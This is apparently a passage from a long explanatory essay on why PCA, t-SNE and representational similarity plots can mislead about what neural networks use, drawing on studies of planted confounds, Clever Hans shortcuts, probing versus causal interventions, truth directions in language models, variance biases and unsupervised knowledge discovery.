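The third study compared networks with recordings from two macaques instead of with a normal network. The recordings came from the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects, while the animals viewed 3,200 images in eight categories. The experimenters added a white patch of five by five pixels to each image, because a single pixel was too weak a cue for networks to learn from so few images. They chose patch positions that mirrored the distances between categories in the recordings. Networks that learned to rely entirely on the patch matched the recordings as well as a network trained on ImageNet and the unaltered images did. The match weakened significantly when the patch positions were uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the geometry of the recordings.

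These patch networks started from random weights, so features left over from ImageNet can't explain the match. But the monkeys had seen the images without patches, so the comparison was between responses to two versions of the images. This makes it weaker evidence than the second study about systems that receive identical inputs.

In the first three studies, the experimenters knew the target geometry and built the confound, or chose the functions and data, to match it. In the fourth, they chose pixel positions without consulting the brain data. The study used 910 images in six categories: human faces, human bodies, animal faces, animal bodies, natural objects and artificial objects. The experimenters placed the pixels by hand to follow the category hierarchy, so pixels for living things were closer to each other than to pixels for objects, and pixels for faces were closer to each other than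 to pixels for bodies. Networks trained on these pixels matched recordings from human inferior temporal cortex as well as a normally trained network did, and significantly better than networks trained on randomly placed pixels.

### Were the confounds too artificial?

A critic could accept all of these results and still doubt that they apply to ordinary photographs, which have no dot that reveals the category. Two features can both predict the category but differ in how far apart they place the categories. For example, airplanes and ships might be similar in texture but different in shape, in which case a network that uses texture and a network that uses shape would have different geometries.

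Dujmović and colleagues answer with the fourth study. Dogs and cats resemble each other in shape, colour and texture, and they differ from airplanes and ships in all three. Many features therefore follow the same hierarchy of categories without anyone arranging it, so networks that rely on different features could have similar geometries. The usual statistical remedies don't help much. Cross-validation tests a result on held-out images, but a confound that runs through the whole collection is in those images too. Counterbalancing, which breaks the link between a confound and the category, requires knowing what the confound is.

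They also concede that their results cannot show whether existing datasets contain such confounds or whether the confounds explain published scores. This is in tension with their statement that the mistaken inference is "not just possible but also probable". In a later version, *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic*, Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues (2024) argue that the confounds likely exist in datasets already in use. But even in the fourth study a person placed the pixels, and extending the result to natural texture or colour depends on an argument about how categories resemble one another. In *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, Malhotra and Bowers (2024) returned to the macaque data to find which visual features allow networks to predict brain activity. They used prediction accuracy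 instead of RSA, and concluded that good predictions are a poor measure of whether a network and the cortex are alike.

This concession matters less for plots than for neuroscience. A neuroscientist wants to know whether a published match is misleading, which depends on how common such confounds are. Someone who reads a plot as proof that a network uses the right features has to rule out the alternatives, and the pixel networks show that one of these can be a trained network that uses different features.

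### Shortcuts that nobody planted

*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence that doesn't rely on a confound that researchers added on purpose. It examined why general-purpose encoders trained by other groups treat certain images as similar. Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was responding to unintended changes in its handler's posture and expression, as *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* recounts. In machine learning, the name refers to right answers that rest on the wrong cue. The study first circulated as a preprint, and BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute where several of its authors work, reports that *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it.

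In the first case, Kauffmann and colleagues trained a classifier to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, using embeddings from PubMedCLIP. PubMedCLIP is a version of CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with their captions, with further training on radiology images. The X-rays came from two sources: a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) archive, collected between 1992 and 2015 and so free of COVID-19, and a newer collection hosted on GitHub, with 342 positive and 193 negative scans.

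On the 140 test scans, the classifier had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on positive and on negative scans) of 88.6%. It classified every NIH scan correctly, but its balanced accuracy on the GitHub scans was 75.2%. It labeled 10 of the 25 GitHub negatives as positive, a rate of 40% with a 95% confidence interval of about 23% to 59%. The overall false positive rate was only 14% because the other 45 negatives were NIH scans.

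To find the cause, the researchers used BiLRP, a method that traces the similarity of two embeddings back to pairs of regions in the two images. In the example pairs of COVID-positive scans, the encoder had rightly placed the two scans near each other, but the similarity came from text-like annotations that appeared on both. The evidence for text in particular comes from BiLRP, because the error rates fit this explanation but could also fit others. Two archives gathered in different decades probably differ in more than their annotations.

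For a more direct test, the researchers took eight truck classes from ImageNet and trained a simple classifier on the embeddings of three encoders, CLIP, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, with an ordinary supervised network as a baseline. BiLRP indicated that CLIP's similarity between two garbage trucks rested partly on a text logo in the corner of both photographs, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins relied on the trucks. The researchers then inserted the logo into every test image, so that it no longer distinguished one class from another. They also trained classifiers on sixteen classes of fish. All three encoders responded to people in these photographs rather than to the fish, so for a second test the researchers kept only images that contained people and rebalanced the classes.

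| Encoder | Trucks, original images | Trucks, logo on every image | Fish, original images | Fish, only images with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Supervised baseline | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The logo test changes only one feature of the photograph, so CLIP's loss of 4.5 points is good evidence that its embeddings depend on the logo. When the researchers removed the parts of an early layer that responded most to text, accuracy with the logo rose to 85.0%. The fish test gives weaker evidence because it compares different photographs, and the ones with people may be harder for other reasons. Even the supervised network lost 2.0 points, but Barlow Twins lost 7.5, which is hard to explain by difficulty alone.

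CLIP and SimCLR are a real-world counterpart to encoders A and B. Both treat the two garbage truck photographs as similar, CLIP partly because of a logo and SimCLR because of the truck. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the difference to how the encoders were trained. Text inside an image helps CLIP match it with a caption. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to give similar embeddings to different crops of the same image, and a person in the middle of a photograph reliably appears in those crops. The researchers didn't compare the encoders' full tables of distances, so they showed a match only on particular pairs of images.

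Looking up the images behind the dots will not always reveal such a shortcut. The same study examined a method for finding factory defects that uses no neural network. It scores each photograph by its pixel-by-pixel distance to the nearest photographs of undamaged products. Part of that distance came from very fine variation between neighbouring pixels, which was unrelated to the defects. When the researchers resized the photographs with a smoother algorithm, the share of defects the method missed rose from 4% to 26%. Image quality had improved, and a person looking at the photographs would have had little reason to expect the method to do worse.

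### From distances to plots

Neither group drew a PCA or t-SNE plot in these experiments. Dujmović and colleagues correlated tables of distances, and Kauffmann and colleagues analysed dot products between the embeddings of images. The findings carry over because PCA and t-SNE compute their pictures from distances, and dot products are closely related to these:

$$\lVert z - z'\rVert^2 = \lVert z\rVert^2 + \lVert z'\rVert^2 - 2\,z^{\top}z'.$$

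For embeddings of about the same length, a larger dot product means a shorter distance. If annotations increase the dot product of two X-rays' embeddings, they also bring those embeddings closer together. A plot that preserves this closeness will show two nearby dots with no sign of the annotations.

A high RSA score does not guarantee identical plots. Doubling every distance would not matter, because the PCA plot would only double in size and t-SNE would double its widths $\sigma_i$, leaving every similarity $p_{ij}$ unchanged. But the pixel experiments used rank correlation, which compares only the order of the distances, and that order can be nearly the same while many individual distances differ. They also measured distance as one minus a correlation, which ignores differences in the overall size of the embeddings that would affect PCA. The normal network and the matching pixel network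 would probably give similar but not identical plots.

Most readers of a plot check only whether the colours separate, which is a much weaker test than whether the geometry matches. Every pixel network in the second study perfectly classified the images with pixels, including the networks with low RSA scores, so each one must separate the ten categories by the time it produces an answer. A plot of a late enough layer could therefore show ten well-separated colours for all of these networks, and a reader who concluded from this that the networks recognise ships and dogs by their appearance would be wrong about all of them.

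### Different geometries for the same function

The reverse also happens: networks that give the same answers can have very different geometries. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove this for networks with two linear layers, $\hat y = W_2 W_1 x$, where the embedding is the hidden layer $h = W_1 x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

$$(W_2 Q^{-1})(Q W_1) = W_2 W_1,$$

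so replacing $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ leaves the output unchanged for every input. The embeddings become $Qh$, and their distances can change drastically.

Suppose two networks classify animals as striped or not. The first computes encoder A's embedding $(3s,\ t)$ and divides the first coordinate by 3. The second computes $(0.3s,\ 5t)$ and divides the first coordinate by 0.3. Both output $s$ for every photograph. On the four original photographs, the first principal component of the first network's embedding separates striped animals from the others and explains 90% of the variance. In the second network's embedding, the first component separates tilted photographs from level ones and explains 99.6%.

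Braun and colleagues found weights that solved a task about a hierarchy of items perfectly while the hidden representations of the items formed the shape of an elephant. In a nonlinear network trained on handwritten digits, they changed the hidden activity for 1,024 images until it resembled a picture of two elephants, and the network's predicted labels stayed the same across the whole training set. RSA was not a reliable guide to function among such solutions. As the researchers moved at random from one perfect linear solution to another, the scores fluctuated unpredictably, whether the networks being compared computed the same function or different ones. The same embeddings can also serve different functions, because a later layer can read them differently. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* concludes that standard similarity measures cannot distinguish networks with the same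 internal circuits from networks that only match in their overall output.

Training does not usually produce elephants. In the linear case, Braun and colleagues identify two families of solutions whose geometry the training data fix completely. One keeps the hidden activity and the output weights as small as possible, and the other keeps all the weights as small as possible. Solutions that withstand random noise in the weights belong to the first family. Performing well on new data or withstanding noisy inputs does not restrict the geometry in this way. Ordinary training may favour small solutions. The digit network started from small weights, and its geometry reflected its task before the researchers altered it. The geometry of a real network may therefore be much less arbitrary than the elephants suggest.

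Networks with the same geometry can still use different input features. In the first family, the weights are free along any direction in which the training inputs never vary. For the four photographs, one such direction is more stripes and less watermark, and encoders A, B and C differ only along it. The second family removes this freedom and gives stripes and watermark equal weight, as encoder C does. Someone who knew from the training that a linear network had reached the smallest possible weights could work out how it treats the two features, but the plot doesn't show whether the weights are that small.

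## If the points separate by colour, does the network use that feature?

People who defend these plots usually point to the colours. If red dots for striped animals lie apart from blue dots for everything else, nobody has to guess what the dots in each group have in common. The plot then seems to show that the network has learned about stripes and relies on them.

This reasoning conflates three claims. Association means that a property correlates with position in the plot. Decodability means that a classifier can predict the property from the embedding, including for inputs it was not trained on. Use means that the network's output depends on the property. Association is the weakest claim about the network and use is the strongest, and evidence for a weaker claim does not establish a stronger one. For example, encoder A ignores watermarks, yet its plot of the four original photographs separates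 perfectly by watermark, and a classifier could predict the watermark from those four embeddings without error.

### Colouring the same plot twice

Colour is added after the layout is computed, so the same layout can be coloured by any number of properties. *Contrastive Image-Metadata Pre-Training for Materials Transmission Electron Microscopy* (2026) colours one t-SNE layout of 733 microscope images by seven recorded properties in turn. Gain changes smoothly across the plot, pixel size forms bands, and some other properties form pockets. According to the caption, the layout also reflects the content of the images, so any such gradient is "one factor among several".

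Points can separate more clearly by a confound than by the property of interest. Laboratories stain tissue differently, for example, so a microscope image of tissue carries traces of the medical centre it came from. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested ten encoders trained on such images, using 2,000 image patches from five cancer types and five centres. They made a t-SNE plot for each encoder and coloured it once by cancer type and once by centre. The cancer types separated to some degree, but the centres generally separated better, which the plots coloured by cancer type did not show. For an encoder called Phikon-v2, the separation by centre was almost perfect, and a classifier trained on its embeddings identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83.0%.

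To find out whether the centre affected predictions, de Jong and colleagues examined the mistakes of a classifier that gives each patch the most common cancer type among its nearest neighbours. If the centre played no role, about 20% of the neighbours responsible for a mistake would come from the patch's own centre. For Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest ones did. This is much better evidence than the plot that the feature is used, although it concerns a classifier built on the embeddings and not the encoder itself.

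### No visible separation

Embeddings can contain information about a property even when the colours are mixed together in the plot. In *Sentence Ambiguity, Grammaticality and Complexity Probes*, Bhattacharya, Zouhar and Bojar (2022) trained small neural networks, called probes, to classify 768-dimensional sentence vectors from language models, for example as complex or simple. In some cases the probe was accurate even though a t-SNE plot of the same vectors showed no groups matching the two classes. The researchers therefore advise that "probes should always precede visual clustering checks using t-SNE".

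They also compared each classifier with a baseline that used only word counts, weighted by how rare each word is. For complexity, the classifiers consistently beat the baseline. For ambiguity, a classifier on vectors from BERT's first layer reached 58%, above the 50% expected from guessing but below the baseline's 66%. The complexity classifiers may have relied on sentence length, because the complex English sentences averaged about 25 words and the simple ones about 14.

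Bhattacharya and colleagues then made groups appear in the ambiguity vectors, which had shown none, by plotting only selected points. They found the two most distant vectors from opposite classes, then kept the half of the data that lay closest to its own class's vector in that pair or farthest from the other class's. t-SNE drew this half as two groups that matched the classes, which it would not have done with a random half. So a plot of selected points can show a clear association even when a classifier does little better than chance on the full data.

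A PCA plot can also fail to show a property that the embeddings contain. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, coloured PCA plots of X-ray embeddings by the patient's sex, race and age and saw no clear pattern. They then trained three kinds of classifier on the embeddings. The table gives the AUC for the encoder MedImageInsight, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

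| Property | Nearest neighbours | Linear classifier | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Race | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Age | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

The linear classifier could use every direction in the embeddings, while the plot showed only two. Even the nearest neighbours carried little information about race, so t-SNE, which mainly preserves neighbourhoods, would probably not have separated the colours either. Sourget and colleagues add that their classifiers do not show whether the encoders use these properties as shortcuts in other tasks.

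### A split that fades in later layers

Hoyt and Owen (2021), in *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour*, tracked a property that the network was not trained to output. They trained a 177-layer network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes, and made t-SNE plots at sixteen depths. Up to layer 49, the class "bag" formed two widely separated groups, one of purses with handles well above the bag and the other of clutches and satchels. The groups had joined by about layer 91 and merged by about layer 163 or 173.

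Hoyt and Owen's explanation is that training did not reward the network for telling the two kinds of bag apart, so the distinction weakened. It remained in the embeddings, however. When they projected the bags onto the direction along which bags varied most, the last layer still showed two peaks, now nearly touching, and the pictures at the two ends showed different kinds of bag. Sandals also had two peaks in intermediate layers, one for flat sandals and one for high-heeled ones, although t-SNE never showed them as two clear groups.

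The early split does not show that the network uses the feature either. Both kinds of bag have the same label, so the network did not need to distinguish them. It may still have used handles to recognise purses, but to find out, one would have to change the handles, or the network's response to them, and see whether the output changes.

### Why decodability does not establish use

The classifiers in these studies are probes. The researcher freezes the encoder, collects embeddings of labelled inputs and trains a simple model to predict the label. A linear probe for a yes-or-no property computes

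$$P(\text{yes} \mid z) = \sigma(w^{\top}z + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training sets the weights $w$ and the offset $b$. Accuracy on new inputs is a more direct test of decodability than a plot, because the probe can use the whole embedding and produces a number to compare with a baseline.

Some of that accuracy may come from the probe's own learning. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) measures this by giving words arbitrary labels that only the probe could have learned. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the arbitrary ones. A probe with low selectivity would have done well with almost any labels.

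Even a highly selective probe does not show whether the network uses the property. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, calls this a main limitation of the method. Suppose an embedding has two coordinates and the network's output is the first. A probe may predict a property perfectly from the second coordinate, even though changing that coordinate never changes the output. One study found that a probe could predict patients' race from disease-detection networks, and concluded that such networks were likely to use race in their decisions. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, replied that the final layer has its own weights and may give no weight to the information the probe uses.

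Networks can retain information that doesn't help with their task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained one network only on past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still read tense from its embeddings with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When similar networks started from random word vectors instead, accuracy fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, still above the 50% expected from guessing.

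A more direct test is to remove the property from the embeddings and see whether the network gets worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with the language model BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered embeddings to BERT's word-prediction layer. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

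| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before | Property removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name (such as person or place) | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

When BERT could see the words in its input, a probe could identify phrase starts well, but removing this information did not hurt BERT's performance. When the experimenters hid the words, as in BERT's training, removing it lowered performance by 0.8 points, while removing random directions lowered it by 0.3, so BERT may use this information slightly.

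Deleting the directions that predict one property also deletes information about any other property that varies with it, so a drop in performance could be due to losing that other property. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by supplying the correct labels separately and retraining the layer after the deletion, which restored performance for most properties.

A network can also use a feature that a probe reads poorly. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied an image network that counts shapes. They used activation patching, which means they copied internal vectors from a run on one image into a run on another, and checked whether the count changed. In the final layers, a probe could read the total count from the vectors at an object's position with over 90% accuracy, but patching those vectors had no effect. In the middle layers, the probe did much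 worse, yet copying one object's vector from a two-object image into a one-object image changed the network's answer from 1 to 2.

### From a plot of true and false statements to an intervention

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) went through all three stages with the LLaMA-2 language models. They wrote sets of simple statements, each set with a fixed template and topic, such as which country a city is in. They first used activation patching to find where in the network a statement's truth affected the model's answer. They then made PCA plots of the embeddings at that point and coloured each statement by whether it was true. True and false statements separated in the two larger models.

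The plots were more informative when they combined several sets of statements. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements about cities separated along one direction, and their negations separated along a roughly perpendicular one. "Larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions. If the separation reflected a single direction for truth, these directions would have matched. Marks and Tegmark suggested that another property, such as how closely two names are associated, might affect the separation. For example, Paris and France are closely associated, but "Paris is in France" is true and "Paris is not in France" is false.

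The researchers used probes to test some of these alternatives. In the larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified Spanish–English translations as true or false with over 95% accuracy. They also trained probes to distinguish likely from unlikely text. These did worse than chance on some sets in which true statements tended to be less likely text, so likelihood alone could not explain the truth probes' results.

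Finally, they changed the embeddings. They took a probe's direction $\theta$, scaled it so that adding it would make the average false statement look like the average true one to the probe, and added it to the embeddings of false statements. If $D$ is the model's probability of answering "TRUE" minus its probability of answering "FALSE", the effect is

$$\frac{D_{\text{false, shifted}} - D_{\text{false}}}{D_{\text{true}} - D_{\text{false}}}.$$

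A value of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model calls false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. For true statements, they subtracted $\theta$ and measured the reverse. These are the results for the 13-billion-parameter model, tested on translations:

| Source of the direction | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|
| City statements and negations, difference between class means | 0.85 | 0.97 |
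| City statements and negations, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Likely and unlikely text, difference between class means | 0.70 | 0.54 |

Unlike the plots and the probes, the intervention gave evidence that the network uses the direction. It also showed that two probes with about the same accuracy on the translations had very different effects on the answers. It did not establish what the direction represents, because truth and likelihood had a correlation of 0.95 among the translations, and a direction taken from likely text also worked fairly well. Marks and Tegmark concede that they cannot distinguish truth from related properties such as being commonly believed.

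A language model has a plausible reason to use information about whether a statement is true. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) proposes that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so this information helps predict the text that follows.

But the answer can depend on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on plain statements about cities at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4, the probes classified plain statements almost perfectly, but between layers 4 and 10 they labelled nearly all true negated statements false and nearly all false ones true. This reversal disappeared in the middle layers. A plot of only plain statements, coloured by truth, would not show it.

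Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested which parts of a truth probe matter to the model's answers. They instructed a Gemma model to answer incorrectly and used a sparse autoencoder to express its embeddings as sums of learned directions. Only 2 of the 16 directions most aligned with the probe were also among the 16 to which the model's answers were most sensitive. Removing directions that ranked high on both measures changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing directions that ranked high only for alignment with the probe changed 6%, and removing random directions changed 1%.

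With further training, a network can also start using information it already represented. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six language models before and after the additional training that turns them into assistants. In every model, probes could detect whether negated statements were true with perfect or near-perfect accuracy, but several of the original models answered poorly when asked whether the statements were true. The additional training corrected their answers. Laubrock traced the change in four models by swapping internal vectors between the two versions of each. By the middle layers, the improvement came from the positions after the statement, which include the question. In earlier layers, the vectors for the statement itself also contributed, strongly in one of the four models.

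## Does a PCA plot show the features that matter most to the network?

PCA ranks directions by variance, which measures only how widely the embeddings spread along each one. How much a direction affects the output also depends on the weights that later layers apply to it, which PCA does not use. The top two directions therefore may not be the ones the network relies on most.

Suppose each embedding has five uncorrelated coordinates. The first is 3 if the input has some easy property and −3 if it does not. The second is 1 or −1 depending on a hard property. The other three are unrelated to either property, and each has a variance of 2. Each property is present in half the inputs.

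| Coordinate | Variance | Share of total | Place in PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy property (±3) | 9 | 56% | 1st |
| Three unrelated coordinates | 2 each | 12.5% each | 2nd to 4th |
| Hard property (±1) | 1 | 6% | 5th |

The plot shows the easy property on one axis and unrelated variation on the other. The hard property is missing, although the next layer can read it without error from the sign of the second coordinate. If the network must output both properties, they matter equally. If it must output only the hard one, the easy one doesn't matter but still dominates the plot.

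Multiplying a coordinate by a constant and dividing the next layer's weight on it by the same constant can reorder the principal components without changing any output, as with the two stripe classifiers described earlier.

t-SNE would have similar trouble. Two inputs that agree on both properties have an average squared distance of 12, all of it from the unrelated coordinates. A difference in the hard property adds 4, and a difference in the easy one adds 36.

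### A network that learns both features perfectly

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, found nearly the same imbalance in trained networks. Each input was a list of 32 zeros and ones, and the network had to report two features of it:

$$f_{\text{easy}} = A, \qquad f_{\text{hard}} = (W + X + Y + Z) \bmod 2.$$

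The easy feature is the value of one input. The hard one is the parity of four others, meaning whether their sum is odd. Knowing three of the four reveals nothing about the parity, because the last one can always flip it. The remaining inputs were noise. (An appendix describes a version with 64 inputs and four copies of $A$. The copies widened the gap between the features slightly.)

The network had four hidden layers, and the experimenters examined the last, just before the two answers are read off. By the end of training, the network's outputs were correct for both features on every test input it had not seen. To measure how strongly the embeddings represented a feature, the experimenters predicted each embedding from that feature's value alone and calculated the share of the total variance the predictions explained. In the five-coordinate example, this gives 56% and 6%. A follow-up paper,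 *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports over 50% for the easy feature and around 5% for the hard one.

A PCA plot of the trained network showed two groups, which matched the two values of the easy feature. Each group contained inputs with both odd and even parity. Someone who saw only this plot would probably conclude that the network did something very simple. The hard feature, parity, appeared on the third component. When the experimenters trained networks on two, three or four easy features along with the hard one, the hard feature moved to the fourth, fifth and sixth components, respectively.

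t-SNE did better at first. With one easy feature, its plot also separated the inputs by parity. With four, a viewer would have struggled to notice the hard feature without markers showing which dots had which parity.

The experimenters also tested the network with its embeddings reduced to their top principal components. With only two components, it still output the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard feature was at chance until they kept at least four. So a summary that preserves most of the variance can completely remove the network's ability to output a feature.

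The researchers then shifted the embeddings along the direction associated with each feature. This could reverse the network's answer about that feature for every input without changing its answers about the other. The hard feature needed a smaller shift, even though its direction had less variance. This is consistent with the example, where moving an embedding by slightly more than 1 unit reverses the sign of the hard coordinate, while reversing the easy one takes slightly more than 3.

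### Why the easy feature takes up more variance

This is partly because the network learns the easy feature first. Even before training, a linear classifier could decode that feature from the network's last hidden layer with at least 98% accuracy. The easy feature's variance also kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while the network was learning the hard feature.

Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on the hard feature alone before adding the easy one, to separate the effect of difficulty from that of learning order. This narrowed the gap in variance between the two features, but the easy one still accounted for more.

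The rest of the explanation is that a network can compute a hard feature in more ways than an easy one. For instance, it can work out whether exactly one of $X$ and $Y$ is 1 by checking that at least one is and that not both are. It can also check for "$X$ but not $Y$" and "$Y$ but not $X$" separately. These methods leave different intermediate results in the embeddings, and the final answer alone predicts those results poorly.

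The experimenters therefore also measured the variance associated with every possible pattern of the inputs behind the hard feature. The gap remained large when the networks had learned both features together, but it disappeared when they had learned the hard feature first, and in some cases the hard feature accounted for slightly more variance. Two networks that give the same answers can therefore produce different PCA plots because they learned their tasks in a different order.

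The variance a feature accounts for also depends on how common the feature is. In another experiment, one easy and one hard feature each appeared in half of the training inputs, and another easy and another hard feature each appeared in a tenth. The networks learned all four perfectly, but the rarer features accounted for less variance than the common ones of the same difficulty.

### Other kinds of network

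A reader can't correct for this bias by assuming that simple features always take up the most variance, because the pattern varies between architectures and even between layers. Lampinen and colleagues trained transformers, the architecture behind most language models, to answer questions about strings of nested brackets. The type of the first bracket accounted for the most variance near the output, while nesting depth, a more complex property, accounted for the most at the end of the encoder, the part that reads the input. In other transformers, features the network had to report earlier in its answer tended to account for more variance than those it reported later.

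The experimenters also trained two types of image network to report the colour, texture and shape of an object. Both learned colour first, and in the plainer convolutional networks colour also accounted for the most variance. In ResNets, which have connections that skip over layers, shape accounted for the most. When the pictures contained three objects and the task included comparing two of them, colour and texture each accounted for more variance than shape in both types.

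Training settings could matter too. In the small networks from the parity experiment, most optimisers (the procedures that adjust the weights), including the popular Adam, came to favour the hard feature if the experimenters switched off random units at a moderate rate during training, but only at the very end. The transformers showed no such reversal.

The experimenters trained these small networks on artificial data and deliberately made the features equally important to the output. In ordinary networks, variance and importance may correlate more often. Lampinen and colleagues cite concurrent research that found that, in ResNets trained on ImageNet, simpler features tended to matter more to the network's decisions, although complex ones also contributed.

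Variance can also affect what a new classifier learns from the embeddings. The researchers trained new classifiers on the embeddings, using a label that both features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied more on the easy one. So the high-variance directions in a PCA plot are a reasonable guide to what a new classifier may use, even when they poorly reflect what the original network can do.

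### Comparisons and interventions inherit the problem

Lampinen and colleagues (2025) consider what this means for other methods, starting with RSA, which compares two networks' tables of distances. In RSA, a network trained on both features looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from networks trained only on the hard one.

In the five-coordinate example, ignoring the unrelated coordinates, a difference in the easy property adds 36 to the squared distance between two embeddings, and a difference in the hard property adds 4. Over many random pairs, these squared distances have a correlation of 0.99 with those from a network that represents only the easy property, and 0.11 with those from a network that represents only the hard one.

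In another comparison, networks trained to compute the same set of hard features had geometries that matched poorly. These networks resembled each other less than they resembled networks trained on easier features of the same inputs. Dujmović and colleagues had already shown that networks using different features can have matching geometries.

Lampinen and colleagues take homomorphic encryption as an extreme case. It scrambles data in a way that still lets a computer perform calculations on it, and anyone with the key can unscramble the result to get what the ordinary calculation would have given. The computation is perfectly systematic, but a PCA plot of the scrambled values would not reveal that. The example proves that a system can compute with internal states that aren't readable. It isn't evidence that neural networks work this way, and they note that such encryption is too slow for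 many practical uses, which may hint at why learning systems settle on simpler formats.

Interventions only partly solve the problem. They test whether a direction affects the output, but researchers must first choose that direction, usually with regression, PCA or clustering. If those tools favour high-variance features, researchers will confirm the influence of those features and may never test the others. A large change along one direction can also mask the contribution of another, so the first may look like the only mechanism. Lampinen and colleagues compare this to the "streetlight effect", the habit of searching where it is easiest to look.

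Ignoring variance and giving every direction equal weight would not help either, because such a method would mostly pick up noise. The network in the parity experiment has only two outputs, so all but two dimensions of its last hidden layer must be irrelevant to its behaviour. The paper instead recommends describing the system's behaviour as completely as possible and then looking for the cause of each part. In the parity experiment, a researcher who had found only the easy direction would see that it did not explain one of the two outputs, and would know to keep looking.

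Lampinen and colleagues still think that analysing representations is useful. The easy feature did affect the network's answers, and the network trained on both features resembled those trained only on the easy one because they shared part of their computation. On this view, it is reasonable to start with the prominent directions but wrong to assume that they are the only ones.

### When the largest direction is a distraction

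That defence applies to networks trained to report the easy feature. In a language model, the most prominent direction may come from something irrelevant to the researcher's question.

One method uses PCA to try to find out what a language model knows without using labelled answers. The researcher gives the model each question twice, once with each of two opposite answers, and records both embeddings. The researcher then standardises the embeddings for each answer separately, takes the difference between the two for every question, runs PCA on the differences and sorts the questions by the sign of the first component. The researcher hopes that the first component separates questions by which answer is correct.

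Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, tested this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on movie reviews with two possible answers, positive and negative. With ordinary prompts, PCA separated the positive reviews from the negative ones well. The researchers then added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. PCA now separated the prompts by that word, and its accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, no better than guessing. A plot of the first three components showed a prominent split between the two words and a weaker one between positive and negative reviews. The information about sentiment was still there, since a classifier trained with labels continued to work well.

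Both prompts in a pair end with the same word, but its effect can remain after the subtraction if the word changes how the model represents the contrast between "positive" and "negative". The differences for "Banana" prompts then centre on one point and those for "Shed" prompts on another, and PCA finds the line joining those points.

In a more realistic version of the test, each prompt described Alice as an expert everyone agreed with and gave her opinion of the review. The researchers chose these opinions at random. PCA sorted the reviews by Alice's opinion. With a model further trained to follow instructions, the researchers had to repeat the opinion several times to get a similarly clear result.

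Farquhar and colleagues caution that the direction may represent whether the opinion and the proposed answer used the same word, rather than Alice's opinion. So although they coloured the plot and found a near-perfect match, they could not say which feature of the text was responsible.

The distraction did not always dominate the plot. In a third test, the prompt stated that Alice always gave wrong answers about companies. PCA still sorted the company texts mostly by their true topic, although the plot showed four groups, divided by both topic and Alice's expected answer.

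A method designed specifically to find knowledge had the same weakness. Contrast-consistent search trains a probe to give each proposed answer a probability $p$ of being true. The two probabilities for a question, $p^+$ and $p^-$, should add up to one, and one of them should be close to zero. The probe therefore minimises

$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min\{p^+, p^-\}^2.$$

Both terms are also zero if $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$, where $h$ is any yes-or-no property of the question, such as whether it ends in "Banana". The formula therefore cannot distinguish knowledge from any other such property. Which property the probe learns depends on which is easiest to find in the embeddings. In the experiments, the probe's predictions agreed with PCA's more often than their accuracies alone would explain.

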